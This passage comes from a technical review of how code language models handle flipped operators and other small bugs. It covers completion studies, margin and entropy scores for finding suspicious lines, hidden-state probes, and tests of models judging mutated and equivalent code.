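| Move completions written for the flipped prefix back to the original one | they pass as often as usual | they pass less often | they pass less often |
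| Put the faulty code in other functions, away from the one to complete | no effect | more mistakes | no effect |

### One small change in a long product

One HumanEval function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. With shorter variable names, a flipped prefix of it looks like this:

```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
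        for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
            if i == j:                  # flipped from i != j
                distance = abs(a - b)   # the prefix ends here
```

The original condition stops the function from comparing a number with itself. After the flip, the function compares each number only with itself, so the distance is always zero. CodeGen-2B's most common completion is the same with either operator: return True if the distance is below the threshold, and return False after the loops. With the flipped operator, this code returns True for any non-empty list and any positive threshold. A correct completion could instead continue with `elif abs(a - b) < threshold:`, followed by `return True`.

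The chain rule shows how the usual ending can survive the flip. The probability of a completion c is a product with one factor per token, so the effect of changing the prefix from s to s′ is a product of ratios:

P(c | s′) / P(c | s) = ∏ᵢ P(cᵢ | s′, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) / P(cᵢ | s, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the usual ending has 15 tokens and flipping the operator lowers the probability of each by 1%. The whole ending then keeps 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, of its probability. If it appeared in 60 of 100 samples before the flip, it would appear in about 52 afterwards and still be the most common.

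For the model to react usefully to the changed operator, at least one factor has to change a lot. In the example, the model has to write `elif` where it would normally start another `if`. Once it has written `if distance`, the remaining tokens are nearly certain regardless of the operator above them, because every later factor also depends on the completion so far. One or two tokens can therefore determine whether the program is correct.

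To see how often models kept the usual ending, Dinh and colleagues compared the most popular sampled completion for each prefix in a pair. The two completions were the same in 90% of the failing cases, and this happened in 93% of the problems that had at least one failing case. The comparison is coarse, since a completion can stay the most popular while losing much of its share. Some matches are also weak evidence that a model is insensitive to the change. When the cut falls so late that only `return False` is missing, almost any model will write it after either prefix, and there may be nothing better to add.

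### How far do the completions shift?

The swap test from the previous section gives a better measure. It attaches completions written for a buggy prefix to the original prefix. The table shows pass@1 in percent, and its last two columns split the total loss into two parts.

| Bugs | Model | A: original prefix, usual completions | B: original prefix, swapped completions | C: buggy prefix | Loss because the completions changed (A − B) | Loss because they no longer fit the prefix (B − C) |
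|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped operators | CodeGen-350M | 43.0 | 31.6 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 30.9 |
| Flipped operators | CodeGen-2B | 54.9 | 40.8 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 37.7 |
| Contest bugs | CodeGen-350M | 27.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 25.1 | 0.1 |
| Contest bugs | CodeGen-2B | 37.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 33.2 | 0.3 |

For both models, 73% of the loss from flipped operators comes from completions that would have been right if the operator had not changed. This is strong evidence that the models are insensitive to the flip, though not completely. When CodeGen-2B's completions for the flipped prefix are tested with the original prefix, they pass 14 points less often than its usual completions, so at least 14 in every 100 must have changed. Very few of those changes helped, since only 3.1% of the programs pass after the flipped prefix.

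These figures are also consistent with many small shifts. The swapped completions keep about 74% of the usual pass rate, which is what we would expect for 20-token completions if each token lost about 1.5% of its probability.

The contest bugs show the opposite pattern. Almost the entire loss comes from completions that fail even after the accepted half of the program, and insensitivity to the change doesn't predict that. Dinh and colleagues take the test results as a sign that the models fail to react to the change in the prefix, but that reading fits only the upper half of the table.

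The contest result is hard to interpret because two problems could lower the swapped score even if the model had overlooked the bug. The first is the mismatched variable names mentioned earlier. Second, the two prefixes may stop at slightly different points, because Dinh and colleagues cut each program in half separately. A completion could then repeat a line or leave one out.

### Familiar patterns and memorised code

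Dinh and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the cause. They suggest that the models don't detect small code changes, fall back on common patterns from their training data, or both. The size of the edit can't be the whole explanation, because in Sternfeld and colleagues' experiments one stray letter in a prompt made a model leave out a security check.

Other research supports the part about common patterns. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) reused the 16,899 Java bugs that Jesse and colleagues had used with Codex. They searched The Stack v2, a public code collection used to train all the models they tested, for the buggy and fixed versions of each line. They found neither version for 67% of the bugs, both for 13%, only the fixed version for 14%, and only the buggy version for 7%.

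Al-Kaswan and colleagues then gave the models the code before each line and sampled five completions. In all four groups, the models wrote the known bug much more often than the known fix. This tendency was strongest when only the bug was in the training data, and having only the fix there helped very little. StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters behaved similarly.

The model favored the buggy version even where neither version was in the collection, so word-for-word memory can't explain all of the preference. The buggy lines probably also resemble code that is common elsewhere, since a programmer once found each of them natural enough to write. The division into groups is rough, though, because the search matches 50-character stretches, which may consist mostly of the code around the line.

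Memory and habit are hard to tell apart in single cases. In one example from Guo and colleagues, a Java method should read data from two objects, `p1` and `p2`, but the original programmer used `p1` both times. GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. It may have memorised the file, or it may have repeated a name that was already in the code.

If a model has memorised a program, one might expect it to recite the program whatever happens to the prefix. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, start from the opposite hypothesis. They expect a model to be more sensitive to small changes in memorised text, because the change breaks the match with the text it learned. Their measure, called memorization advantage, is

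|P(y | x) − P(y | x′)|

where x is a passage from the training data, y is what follows it and x′ is a similar passage that the model has not seen. As an illustration, they corrupted a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text little by little and asked GPT-4o to complete them. Its performance on the poem collapsed abruptly, while its performance on the news text declined gradually.

Djiré and colleagues approximate this measure for code by making increasingly strong edits, all small enough for a person to ignore, and recording the largest drop in output quality from one step to the next. They tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, while Qwen2.5-Coder's stayed below 0.4 on most benchmarks. On Defects4J, the collection that Guo and colleagues used, sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other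 repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues see this as a sign that the models generalise on Defects4J. Their result doesn't contradict the large share of exact copies that Guo and colleagues found for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o is not an open model and was not among those they tested.

High sensitivity does not prove memorization, because a model may also fail on an altered input that it never learned to handle. But if the hypothesis is right, an unchanged completion after a flip typically looks more like the effect of a common pattern than of word-for-word memorization. The model would have seen the pattern, such as a pair of loops that compares every two items in a list, in thousands of slightly different programs and learned to write the same ending after all of them.

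However, in Ismailov and Asanova's experiments, a function's original name was often enough for a model to produce the familiar solution, even after most of the description had been removed.

### Flawed code after flawed code

An example with invented numbers shows how imitation can lower a model's success rate. Suppose careful programmers wrote 80% of the training data and finish a function correctly 90% of the time, while careless ones wrote the rest and succeed 40% of the time. A model that matches this data will write a correct ending 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of the time. Now suppose the prefix contains a mistake that careless programmers make more often, which lowers the probability that the author is careful from 80% to 40%. The model's success rate falls to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 60%, even though it has not lost any ability and still predicts the data correctly.

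The best evidence for imitation is a 2021 experiment in which OpenAI's Codex team put three subtly wrong solutions to other problems in the prompt before a new problem. Codex did worse after these than after three correct solutions, and the gap grew with model size. Telling the model to write correct code narrowed the gap only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones, so some of the gap comes from the help that correct examples give.

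This design separates the explanations better than the flipped-operator benchmark does. Constraint can't explain the result, because the mistakes were in other functions. An insensitive model would have done equally well after faulty and correct solutions, but Codex did worse after faulty ones, so its output must have depended on mistakes about as small as a flipped operator. However, Codex was given three faulty functions, while a flipped prefix contains only one wrong token.

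The Codex team also considered whether unusual code simply makes the model perform worse. They thought this unlikely to matter much because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the mistakes to be common ones. The experiment did not test this explanation, because it included no code that looked odd but was harmless.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a paper on tasks where larger language models do worse, classes the Codex result as "unwanted imitation". It notes that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after faulty solutions, but that the gap between their results on clean and faulty prompts was wider. It explains this by assuming that buggy code in the training data is likely to be followed by more buggy code. The assumption is reasonable, but the paper doesn't measure it or repeat the Codex experiment.

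The gap between scores on original and flipped operators shows a similar trend with model size, but it can't count as a replication. In the 2023 results, the gap between the original and the flipped prefix is 42 points for CodeGen-350M, 52 for CodeGen-2B and 65 for CodeGen-16B. All three models score below 5% after a flip, so the gap grows because larger models score higher on the original prefix, and models insensitive to the flip would show the same trend.

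The swap test also limits how much imitation can explain. If CodeGen-2B had continued flipped prefixes with generally worse code, its completions would have failed after the original prefix too. Such failures can account for at most 14 of the 52 points it lost. Imitation could explain more of the contest results, where completions written for the rejected half mostly fail after the accepted half as well. Rejected contest programs also fit the imitation explanation better, because their authors did finish them wrongly.

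### When the model can only append

In the remaining failures in Dinh and colleagues' samples, the most popular completion changed. They conjecture that the model may have recognised the problem in these cases and still failed, because workarounds for a mistake are probably rare in high-quality code. This fits a remark by Wang and colleagues that code models commonly learn from finished and reviewed code. A programmer who notices a reversed condition will normally correct it, so the finished file contains neither the mistake nor a workaround. But neither group counted workarounds in the training data.

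In an example from Wang and colleagues, CodeGen-2B reacted to a flipped operator but still wrote an incorrect function. Given the start of the bank balance function with `-=` in place of `+=`, it also reversed the return values. The function therefore returns False as soon as it processes an initial deposit, even if a later withdrawal overdraws the account.

The successful use of `continue` that Dinh and colleagues report comes from the function with the two loops. The flip is the same as in the code above, but the prefix stops one line earlier, after `if i == j:`. CodeGen-2B then wrote `continue`, which skips comparing a number with itself, and compared the other pairs correctly.

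The model may not have detected any mistake in this case. Programmers often write `if i == j: continue` in loops like these, so the flip turned one familiar opening into another. When the cut comes one line later, the flipped prefix no longer matches a common correct program, and the most common completion is the usual one, which is wrong here. Two cases from a single function are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model can compensate for a flip when the code that works after it is a common pattern.

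The effect of the flip's position suggests something similar. CodeGen-2B does relatively well when the flipped operator is on or near the last line of the prefix. Fewer lines then depend on the wrong operator, which leaves more room for a workaround. Insensitivity could also explain this, since a model might give more weight to nearby tokens and so respond less to a distant flip.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the constraint directly with the test described earlier, which checked whether any of 100 completions from CodeGen-16B passed. Buggy prefixes did worse than clean ones on flipped operators, on contest bugs and on the altered MBPP problems.

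The test can easily miss a correct ending. If a model writes a correct ending once in 100 tries on average, it will still fail 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If it does so once in 1,000 tries, the probability is 90%. An insensitive model would also score low, because it would keep writing the usual wrong ending. So the result shows that CodeGen-16B rarely finds a way around the mistake, but not whether the prefix or the model is the cause.

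A similar ambiguity affects Dinh and colleagues' results with more attempts. From pass@1 to pass@100, the score rose less when models continued a buggy prefix than when they worked from the description alone. Dinh and colleagues attribute this to the prefix limiting what the model can write, but a model that repeats one familiar ending would also gain little from extra attempts.

A more informative test would compare the model's probability for a working ending, such as the `elif` line above, before and after the flip. If the probability rises sharply but stays low, the model reacts to the flip but doesn't write the ending because such code is rare. If it hardly moves, the model is insensitive to the flip. Another test would let the model rewrite the earlier lines. If it still leaves the flipped operator in place, lack of room for a workaround can't be why it carries on as before.

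## Do a model's probabilities or hidden states reveal the flipped operator?

A model's probabilities often reveal the flipped operator. A code model computes a probability for every token it reads, as well as for those it writes, so one can search a prefix for places where the code differs from what the model expected. When Dinh and colleagues did this with prefixes containing a flipped operator, the line that stood out most was the one with the flip in about 82% of cases. Yet the models they tested mostly continued such prefixes as if the operator had not been flipped.

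### The margin score

The margin score of a token is the probability of the model's most likely token at that position minus the probability of the token that is actually there:

margin(xᵢ) = maxₓ P(x | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The score is 0 when the code contains the token the model rated most probable, and close to 1 when the model gave almost all the probability to a different token. Dinh and colleagues use the example of the function that looks for two close numbers in a list, where the flip changes `if i != j:` to `if i == j:`. At the operator, the model gives `!=` a probability of 0.95 and `==` a probability of 0.01, so the margin score of `==` is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

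The token's probability alone would be a worse guide than the margin. Suppose the model is predicting the first word of a new statement and spreads its probability over dozens of variable names, with 0.10 for the most likely. If the programmer used a name with a probability of 0.01, that name is as improbable as the flipped `==`, but its margin is only 0.09. No name had a high probability, so the low probability of the programmer's choice is weak evidence that the code is wrong.

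To find the suspicious line, Dinh and colleagues combined each line's non-zero token scores, using either their maximum or their average, and picked the line with the highest result. The average can hide a flip. If the flipped line has scores of 0.94, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.06, its average is 0.30, and a harmless line whose only non-zero score is 0.35 would score higher. The maximum would pick the flipped line. The average could work better for human mistakes, which may spread over several tokens. The results lean in these directions, but the choice of method changed the pass rate by at most two points after the chosen line was automatically rewritten.

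The method found the right line in about 82% of flipped prefixes and 53% of contest prefixes. The contest figure is rough because Dinh and colleagues counted the first line that behaved differently in the rejected and accepted programs as the right one, and the real mistake may be elsewhere. Guessing also succeeds fairly often in short prefixes, a quarter of the time with four lines and half the time with two, as in the plural-noun program. The 82% is still far above what guessing could achieve on most flipped prefixes.

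### Why a low probability changes nothing later

Dinh and colleagues use the same example to show a high margin score and a completion that does not account for the flipped operator. The two results are compatible because they concern different probabilities. If s is the code before the operator, o the operator and c the completion, the margin score depends on P(o | s), while the completion depends on P(c | s, o). The second probability is conditioned on the operator, so the 0.01 probability of `==` is not a factor in it.

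Training doesn't teach the model to react to the mismatch either. The model learns to predict the next token after whatever text came before, including text to which it would have assigned a low probability. The margin score therefore reflects the model's prediction before it read the operator, but doesn't show whether the mismatch affects any later computation. A tool outside the model has to compare the prediction with the actual operator and act on the result.

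Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a similar split in real Java bugs. They recorded the probability of every token in the buggy line and in the fixed line. When they compared the two lines by their least likely token, the models favoured the fix, even for bugs where neither version was in the training data. Memory of the fixed file therefore can't be the whole explanation. Comparing the lines by their most likely token gave the same result. Yet when sampled, the same models wrote the bug more often than the fix, as noted earlier.

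Line length could explain some of this. Suppose a buggy line has 6 tokens, each with a probability of 0.80, and the fixed line adds a condition and has 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.85. The least likely token in the fixed line is more probable than the least likely token in the buggy line (0.85 against 0.80). But the probability of writing the whole line is 0.80⁶ = 26% for the bug and 0.85¹² = 14% for the fix, so the model writes the bug almost twice as often. These numbers are invented, but an effect of length would fit the earlier finding that Codex reproduced bugs most strongly when the fix added a condition to an `if`.

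The result also depends on the measure used to summarise the probabilities. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly a set of numbers is spread, favoured the buggy line when only the bug was in the training data. A claim that a model "prefers" correct code therefore means little unless the measure is stated.

### Buggy lines are less predictable

The idea of finding bugs by looking for improbable code is older than large language models. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) used an n-gram model, which estimates the next token from counts of what followed the same few tokens elsewhere. The model also used counts from the file itself, since programmers often repeat themselves within a file, and it used the code after a token as well as the code before it.

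They measured each line by its entropy, the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | context)

Ray and colleagues collected 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects and treated the lines that each commit removed as buggy. In commits that removed at most two lines from a file, the buggy lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more entropy than other lines. Each extra bit means that a typical token in the line is half as likely, so a typical token in these buggy lines was about a third as likely as one in other lines. With commits of up to 30 removed lines, the gap shrank to about 0.8 bits, probably because large commits also remove many harmless lines.

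Fixing a bug usually made the code more predictable. In the networking library Netty, for example, one line called `setSuccess`, while the same file called `trySuccess` three times in similar places. Correcting the call lowered the line's entropy from 5.96 to 1.34 bits. A flipped operator in a familiar loop is similar, because the surrounding code makes one token very likely and the programmer has written another.

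Despite the difference in averages, buggy and correct lines overlap a lot in how surprising they are. A reviewer who read the most surprising 5% of lines first did only 17% better than one who read lines at random. Lines that declare new classes or methods are always surprising because they are full of new names. Ray and colleagues therefore compared each line with others of the same grammatical type and gave more weight to types that had often contained bugs. The adjusted method did more than twice as well as random reading and about as well as PMD and FindBugs, two common tools that search code for known kinds of mistakes.

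### Surprising code can be correct

Ray and colleagues also show cases where the method fails. A correct line that writes to a log had high entropy only because nothing like it had appeared in the project before. In another case, a programmer copied a statement about `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The mistaken statement had low entropy because it was familiar, and correcting it raised the entropy by 5.75 bits.

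A similar problem affects operators. If a model gives `<` a probability of 0.55 and `<=` a probability of 0.40, a programmer who writes `<=` by mistake gets a margin score of only 0.15. The two operators differ only at the boundary, and both are common in almost every context. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) opens with an example in which GPT-4o was asked to rotate the digits of a number, but to reverse them if the shift was greater than the number of digits. Its program failed because of one wrong token, `>=`. A full reversal such as `<` to `>=` should be easier to spot, because usually only one of the two makes sense.

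Evidence that an operator is wrong can also come after it. The line `if i == j:` is right when `continue` follows it, but almost certainly wrong when the next line computes the distance. The text before the operator is identical in both programs, so the margin score is 0.94 in both.

A model that reads the code on both sides of the operator can avoid this, but in autocompletion the flipped operator is sometimes on the last line, with no later code to read.

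### Why most alarms are false

The 82% and 53% come only from prefixes that contain a bug. The method always picks a line, so it would also pick one in a correct prefix. A useful tool for ordinary code has to flag some lines and not others, and then the share of lines that are wrong matters as much as the quality of the score.

Suppose a tool flags 80% of the wrong lines and 10% of the correct ones. If r is the share of lines that are wrong, the share of alarms that are real is

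0.8r / (0.8r + 0.1(1 − r))

The table applies this to 100,000 lines. The 80% and 10% are hypothetical.

| Share of lines that are wrong | Real alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| 7% | 5,600 | 9,300 | 38% |
| 0.15% | 120 | 9,985 | 1.2% |

The top row is for a five-line prefix with one flipped operator. The 7% comes from an estimate, cited by Dinh and colleagues, that developers write 70 bugs per 1,000 lines, which is 7% if each bug takes up one line. The 0.15% comes from Ray and colleagues, who counted 88,058 buggy lines and 58,374,475 unchanged ones. Their count is rough because it leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed yet and adds up unchanged lines across many snapshots of the same projects.

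In the bottom row, a programmer would have to check more than 80 alarms to find one real mistake. If the tool flagged only 1% of correct lines, a tenth as many as before, and caught just as many bugs, there would still be about eight false alarms for every real one. Raising the margin a token must reach before the tool reacts reduces false alarms, but it also makes the tool miss more flips.

The top two rows may be closer to autocompletion. Dinh and colleagues point out that code in progress probably contains more mistakes than the finished code of popular projects. But even at 7%, most alarms in this example are false.

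### Searching where a test has failed

One way round the problem is to look only at code that is already under suspicion. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) first ranked lines by how often failing tests run them compared with passing tests. This method often gives many lines the same score. They then re-sorted its top 6 or 10 lines by entropy, which they computed with InCoder, StarCoder and Code Llama. The models saw the code before and after each line.

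The number of bugs with the faulty line ranked in the top five rose from 94 to 145, out of 395 in Defects4J, the Java bug collection described earlier. In one of these bugs, a charting program calls a method on an object that may not exist. The tests alone ranked the faulty line tenth, and sorting the first ten lines by entropy moved it to second.

If one of ten lines on the shortlist is wrong, r is 10%, and even a mediocre signal helps. But producing the shortlist requires a failing test, which a programmer in the middle of writing a function usually doesn't have. The bugs are also old and public, so the models may have seen the corrected files in training. If so, the buggy lines could get low probabilities simply because they differ from the files the models memorized.

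Yang and colleagues themselves call it a mistake to treat predictability as correctness. A model scores one token at a time, so it can rate a subtly wrong program spread over several ordinary lines as more predictable than a correct program written as one dense line.

### Mistakes that the model made itself

A model's surprise should work best for finding mistakes that someone else put into the code. When a model writes a program at temperature 0, it always picks the token it ranks most likely, so every margin score is zero, even for wrong tokens. The raw probabilities can still vary, but they turn out to help little in finding mistakes.

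Gros and Devanbu measured how well various methods could predict which lines needed changing in programs written by GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. When a program failed its tests, they had stronger models look for the smallest change that made it pass, and labelled the changed lines as wrong.

They report two measures, AUC and a skill score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct line gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The skill score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves by comparing a method's mean squared error with that of a baseline that gives every line the same probability, the overall share of correct lines. If 10% of lines are wrong, the baseline's error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A method with an error of 0.12 would have a skill score of (0.09 − 0.12) / 0.09 = −0.33, meaning it does worse than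 the baseline.

The raw token probabilities scored −0.34 for GPT-4o and −1.18 for Qwen. The table shows whole-line results after a correction that stretches or shifts each method's probabilities to fit known outcomes.

| Method | GPT-4o: AUC | GPT-4o: skill | Qwen: AUC | Qwen: skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with five other samples | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
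| Probe on a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Probe on a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The second method generates five more programs for the same task and checks how much of each line reappears in them. The last two rows use hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token at each layer, which summarise the token and the text before it. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers without changing the model. Gros and Devanbu couldn't read GPT-4o's hidden states, so they ran its code through a Qwen model and probed that model's hidden states instead.

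The probes are clearly better at detecting errors than the output probabilities, but their advantage depends on the test data being similar to their training data. When the probe on the smaller model was trained on other datasets and then applied to GPT-4o's HumanEval programs, its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On functions from real GitHub projects, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the five extra samples.

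### Hidden states and mutants

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, come closest to testing flipped operators. They studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder, OpenCoder and CodeLlama. From pairs of correct and incorrect programs they built a "correctness direction", which in its best form is a simple difference of averages:

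v = (mean hidden state of the correct programs) − (mean hidden state of the incorrect programs)

A new program's score is how far its hidden state points along v. Programs with higher scores more closely resemble the correct programs.

The experiment started with pairs of programs, each made up of a reference solution and a failed attempt by a language model. The test was to pick the correct program from four candidates, where guessing gives 25%. Averaged over all settings, the direction was right 56.7% of the time on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that use external libraries, and 52.8% on HumanEval. The best settings did much better, but they differed between the benchmarks. Averaging the hidden states over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, while reading only the last token worked better on HumanEval.

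A failed attempt may differ from the reference solution in variable names, length and algorithm, and the direction could reflect any of these differences. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore built new pairs in which the wrong program is a mutant of the right one. They used 20 kinds of mutation, including changing `a == b` to `a != b`, `a and b` to `a or b`, and `a + b` to `a - b`, as well as changing constants and deleting statements. They kept only the mutants that failed the tests, which left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

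| Direction built from | Test | Guessing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions and their mutants | Tell new solutions from their mutants | 50% | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Solutions and their mutants | Pick the correct one of four candidates | 25% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Solutions and failed attempts | Pick the correct one of four candidates | 25% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

On BigCodeBench, the direction separates solutions from their mutants well but is worse than guessing at picking the correct candidate. Part of the problem is the layer, which the researchers had chosen because it worked best on mutants. Choosing it on the benchmark's own candidates instead raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%. Even at the layer that did best on the test, the direction reached only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for the direction built from failed attempts. On HumanEval, the loss was small throughout.

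Superficial differences don't seem to explain the result. Ribeiro and colleagues had another model rewrite the mutants without changing their behaviour, kept the 10,847 rewrites that failed in the same way as before, and added them to the data. Accuracy on new pairs and on the four candidates changed by less than two points. Their explanation is that recognising a damaged copy of a program is a different task from judging an independent attempt.

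The direction might partly measure how improbable a token is under the model. A mutant contains a token that the model would probably not have written, while a model's own failed attempt consists mostly of high-probability tokens. A direction that responds to improbable tokens would separate mutants from originals but be of little use for detecting wrong programs made of probable ones. The study doesn't test this, but it would fit the weak results for token probabilities on GPT-4o's own mistakes.

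For flipped operators, the 83.3% and 71.6% matter more than the failure to transfer, because a flip is this kind of damage. But they are averages over all 20 kinds of mutation, and the most common kind on BigCodeBench, at about 31%, was deleting a statement. The programs were also complete, so the hidden states could reflect evidence that comes after the mutation and may be missing from a prefix. The figures also don't show that the models use this information when they write code. Ribeiro and colleagues note that earlier research found probes can detect properties that a model doesn't use.

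In the test, the probe also sees both versions of the program and only has to pick the right one, while an editor has a single version. A tool could create the other version itself by flipping each operator in turn and checking whether the score rises. If a correct function has five operators and errors are independent, the BigCodeBench accuracy of 83.3% means that all five comparisons would be right only 0.833⁵ = 40% of the time. The tool would raise at least one false alarm on the other 60% of such functions.

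## Can a model tell a harmful change from a harmless one when asked to check code?

A programmer can show a model finished code and ask whether it is correct, instead of searching the model's probabilities or hidden states for signs of a mistake. This is easier for the model than completing code that contains a flipped operator, because it sees the code on both sides of the operator and only has to report the flip, not write code that works around it.

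A model that checks code has to flag changes that alter what the program does and pass changes that don't. A score on only one of these tasks means little, because a checker that rejects everything catches every flipped operator, and one that accepts everything never raises a false alarm.

### Does the code match its description?

Li and Shin measured the first ability in early 2024, on models that are now several generations old. Their method, mutation-based consistency testing, starts from a description and a correct program:

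1. Ask the model whether the program matches the description, and drop the pair if the answer is no.
2. Make mutants of the program.
3. Ask the same question about each mutant, with the original description.
4. Divide the number of mutants the model flags by the number it was asked about, and multiply by 100.

Li and Shin prompted the model to answer "1" if the code matched the description completely and "2" otherwise. They limited the reply to one token, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. The programs came from HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in Python, C++, Java, Go, JavaScript and Rust. From 38,018 possible mutants, they drew 100 at random for each combination of language and kind of mutation, 2,400 in total.

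| Kind of mutation | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operator | `a + b` to `a - b` | 38.7 | 90.3 |
| Relational operator | `a < b` to `a >= b` | 25.7 | 81.5 |
| Boolean operator | `a and b` to `a or b` | not tested | not tested |
| Literal value | `10` to `9` | 20.7 | 84.0 |
| Deleted statement | one line removed | 51.3 | 85.2 |

GPT-3.5 missed about three in four relational changes. GPT-4 missed fewer than one in five, though relational operators were still its weakest category. Some of GPT-4's misses may be correct answers, because Li and Shin describe no step that removes equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code. The boolean row is empty because they swap `and` and `or` only to explain what a mutant is.

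Adding a worked example to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its average score from 33.0 to 85.2. The example showed the function that looks for two close numbers, with a multiplication where the subtraction should be, followed by the corrected code and the answer "2". The score for relational operators rose from 30.0 to 82.7. The paper doesn't explain why this starting score differs from the 25.7 above.

Li and Shin take this as a sign that one example greatly improves the model's understanding. But the model could also have copied the example's answer, "2", which is the right answer for every mutant. Copying it would score 100 without reading the code. Ruling this out would require knowing how often GPT-3.5 rejected correct programs with the new prompt, which Li and Shin don't report.

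### One program, broken and rewritten

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, tested whether models can recognize both harmful and harmless changes to the same programs. They took 332 correct functions, 236 in Java and 96 in Python, that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both accepted as correct. For each function, they made a random mutant and a rewrite that behaves the same, for example with a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop, a renamed variable or an unused statement. They then asked both models to judge the new versions.

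| Model | Language | Mutants flagged | Equivalent rewrites passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Java | at least 88% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | Python | 97% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | Java | at least 88% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | Python | at least 88% | 46% |

GPT-3.5 rejected most of the mutants, but in Python it also rejected 54% of the harmless rewrites, so much of its success on mutants may come from a tendency to reject code. The gap between the two rejection rates is a fairer measure. In Python, GPT-4 rejected 97% of the mutants and 36% of the rewrites, a gap of 61 points. The gap for GPT-3.5 is at least 34 points.

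The rewrites may not have caused all the false alarms. Crupi and colleagues chose functions that the models had already accepted, and the models may have accepted some of them by chance. The study doesn't include a second check of the unchanged functions, which would have shown how often the models reverse their verdicts without a rewrite.

Mutants were also much easier to catch than other wrong programs. In the main part of the study, eight models judged 2,686 functions written by people or by the models themselves. GPT-4 was the best judge, but it rejected only 50% of the wrong Java functions and 65% of the wrong Python ones. It also rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones, so the gap between the two rejection rates was 22 points in Java and 11 in Python. Ribeiro and colleagues' correctness direction showed a similar difference between mutants and other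 wrong programs on BigCodeBench, and there too mutants may stand out because they contain an improbable token.

GPT-4 also rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, all of which pass their tests. The researchers read a sample of wrongful rejections by all eight models. In about a third, the model had criticised statements that weren't in the function or reported a requirement as missing when the code met it.

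These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones show a similar imbalance. In *RTLReviewBench* (November 2026), twelve models reviewed code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a mutant and a version with a real mistake made by a language model. The models missed the mutant in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8%) and the real mistake in 28 of 504 (5.6%). They rejected 21% to 22% of the correct designs.

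A benchmark built only from mutants would therefore make these reviewers look somewhat better at catching bugs than they are, and would not measure their main weakness. As with margin scores, most rejections would be false alarms if only a small share of the designs were wrong.

### When a changed operator changes nothing

Some operator changes are harmless, and recognising them takes more than knowing what the operators mean. This function adds up the numbers in a list:

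```python
def total(values):
    s = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(values):    # mutant: while i != len(values)
        s += values[i]
        i += 1
    return s
```

The mutant replaces "less than" with "not equal". These two conditions disagree only when `i` is greater than the length of the list. But `i` starts at 0 and goes up by 1, so it reaches the length before it could exceed it, and both loops stop there. For `[5, 7]`, both conditions are true when `i` is 0 or 1 and false when it is 2. The same reasoning holds for every list, including the empty one, so the mutant is equivalent to the original.

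If the last line of the loop were `i += 2`, the function would add up every second number. For a list of three numbers, `i` would be 0, then 2, then 4. The original would stop at 4 because 4 is not less than 3. The mutant would continue because 4 is not equal to 3, and it would crash when it looked up `values[4]`. The same operator change would now be a bug because of a line two lines below the operator.

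Shu and colleagues tested whether models can recognise equivalent mutants in Java and C. They removed the comments, showed the model the original method and the mutant, and asked whether the two always give the same output for the same input. They report precision, recall and F1, a combination of the two, averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants. These averages are hard to interpret, but it is possible to work backwards from them to the counts:

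| Detector | Language | Harmful mutants recognised | Equivalent mutants recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a prompt | Java | 1,377 of 1,401 (98%) | 23 of 249 (9%) |
| GPT-4, with a prompt | C | 89 of 91 (98%) | 23 of 453 (5%) |
| UniXCoder, fine-tuned | Java | 1,392 of 1,401 (99%) | 160 of 249 (64%) |
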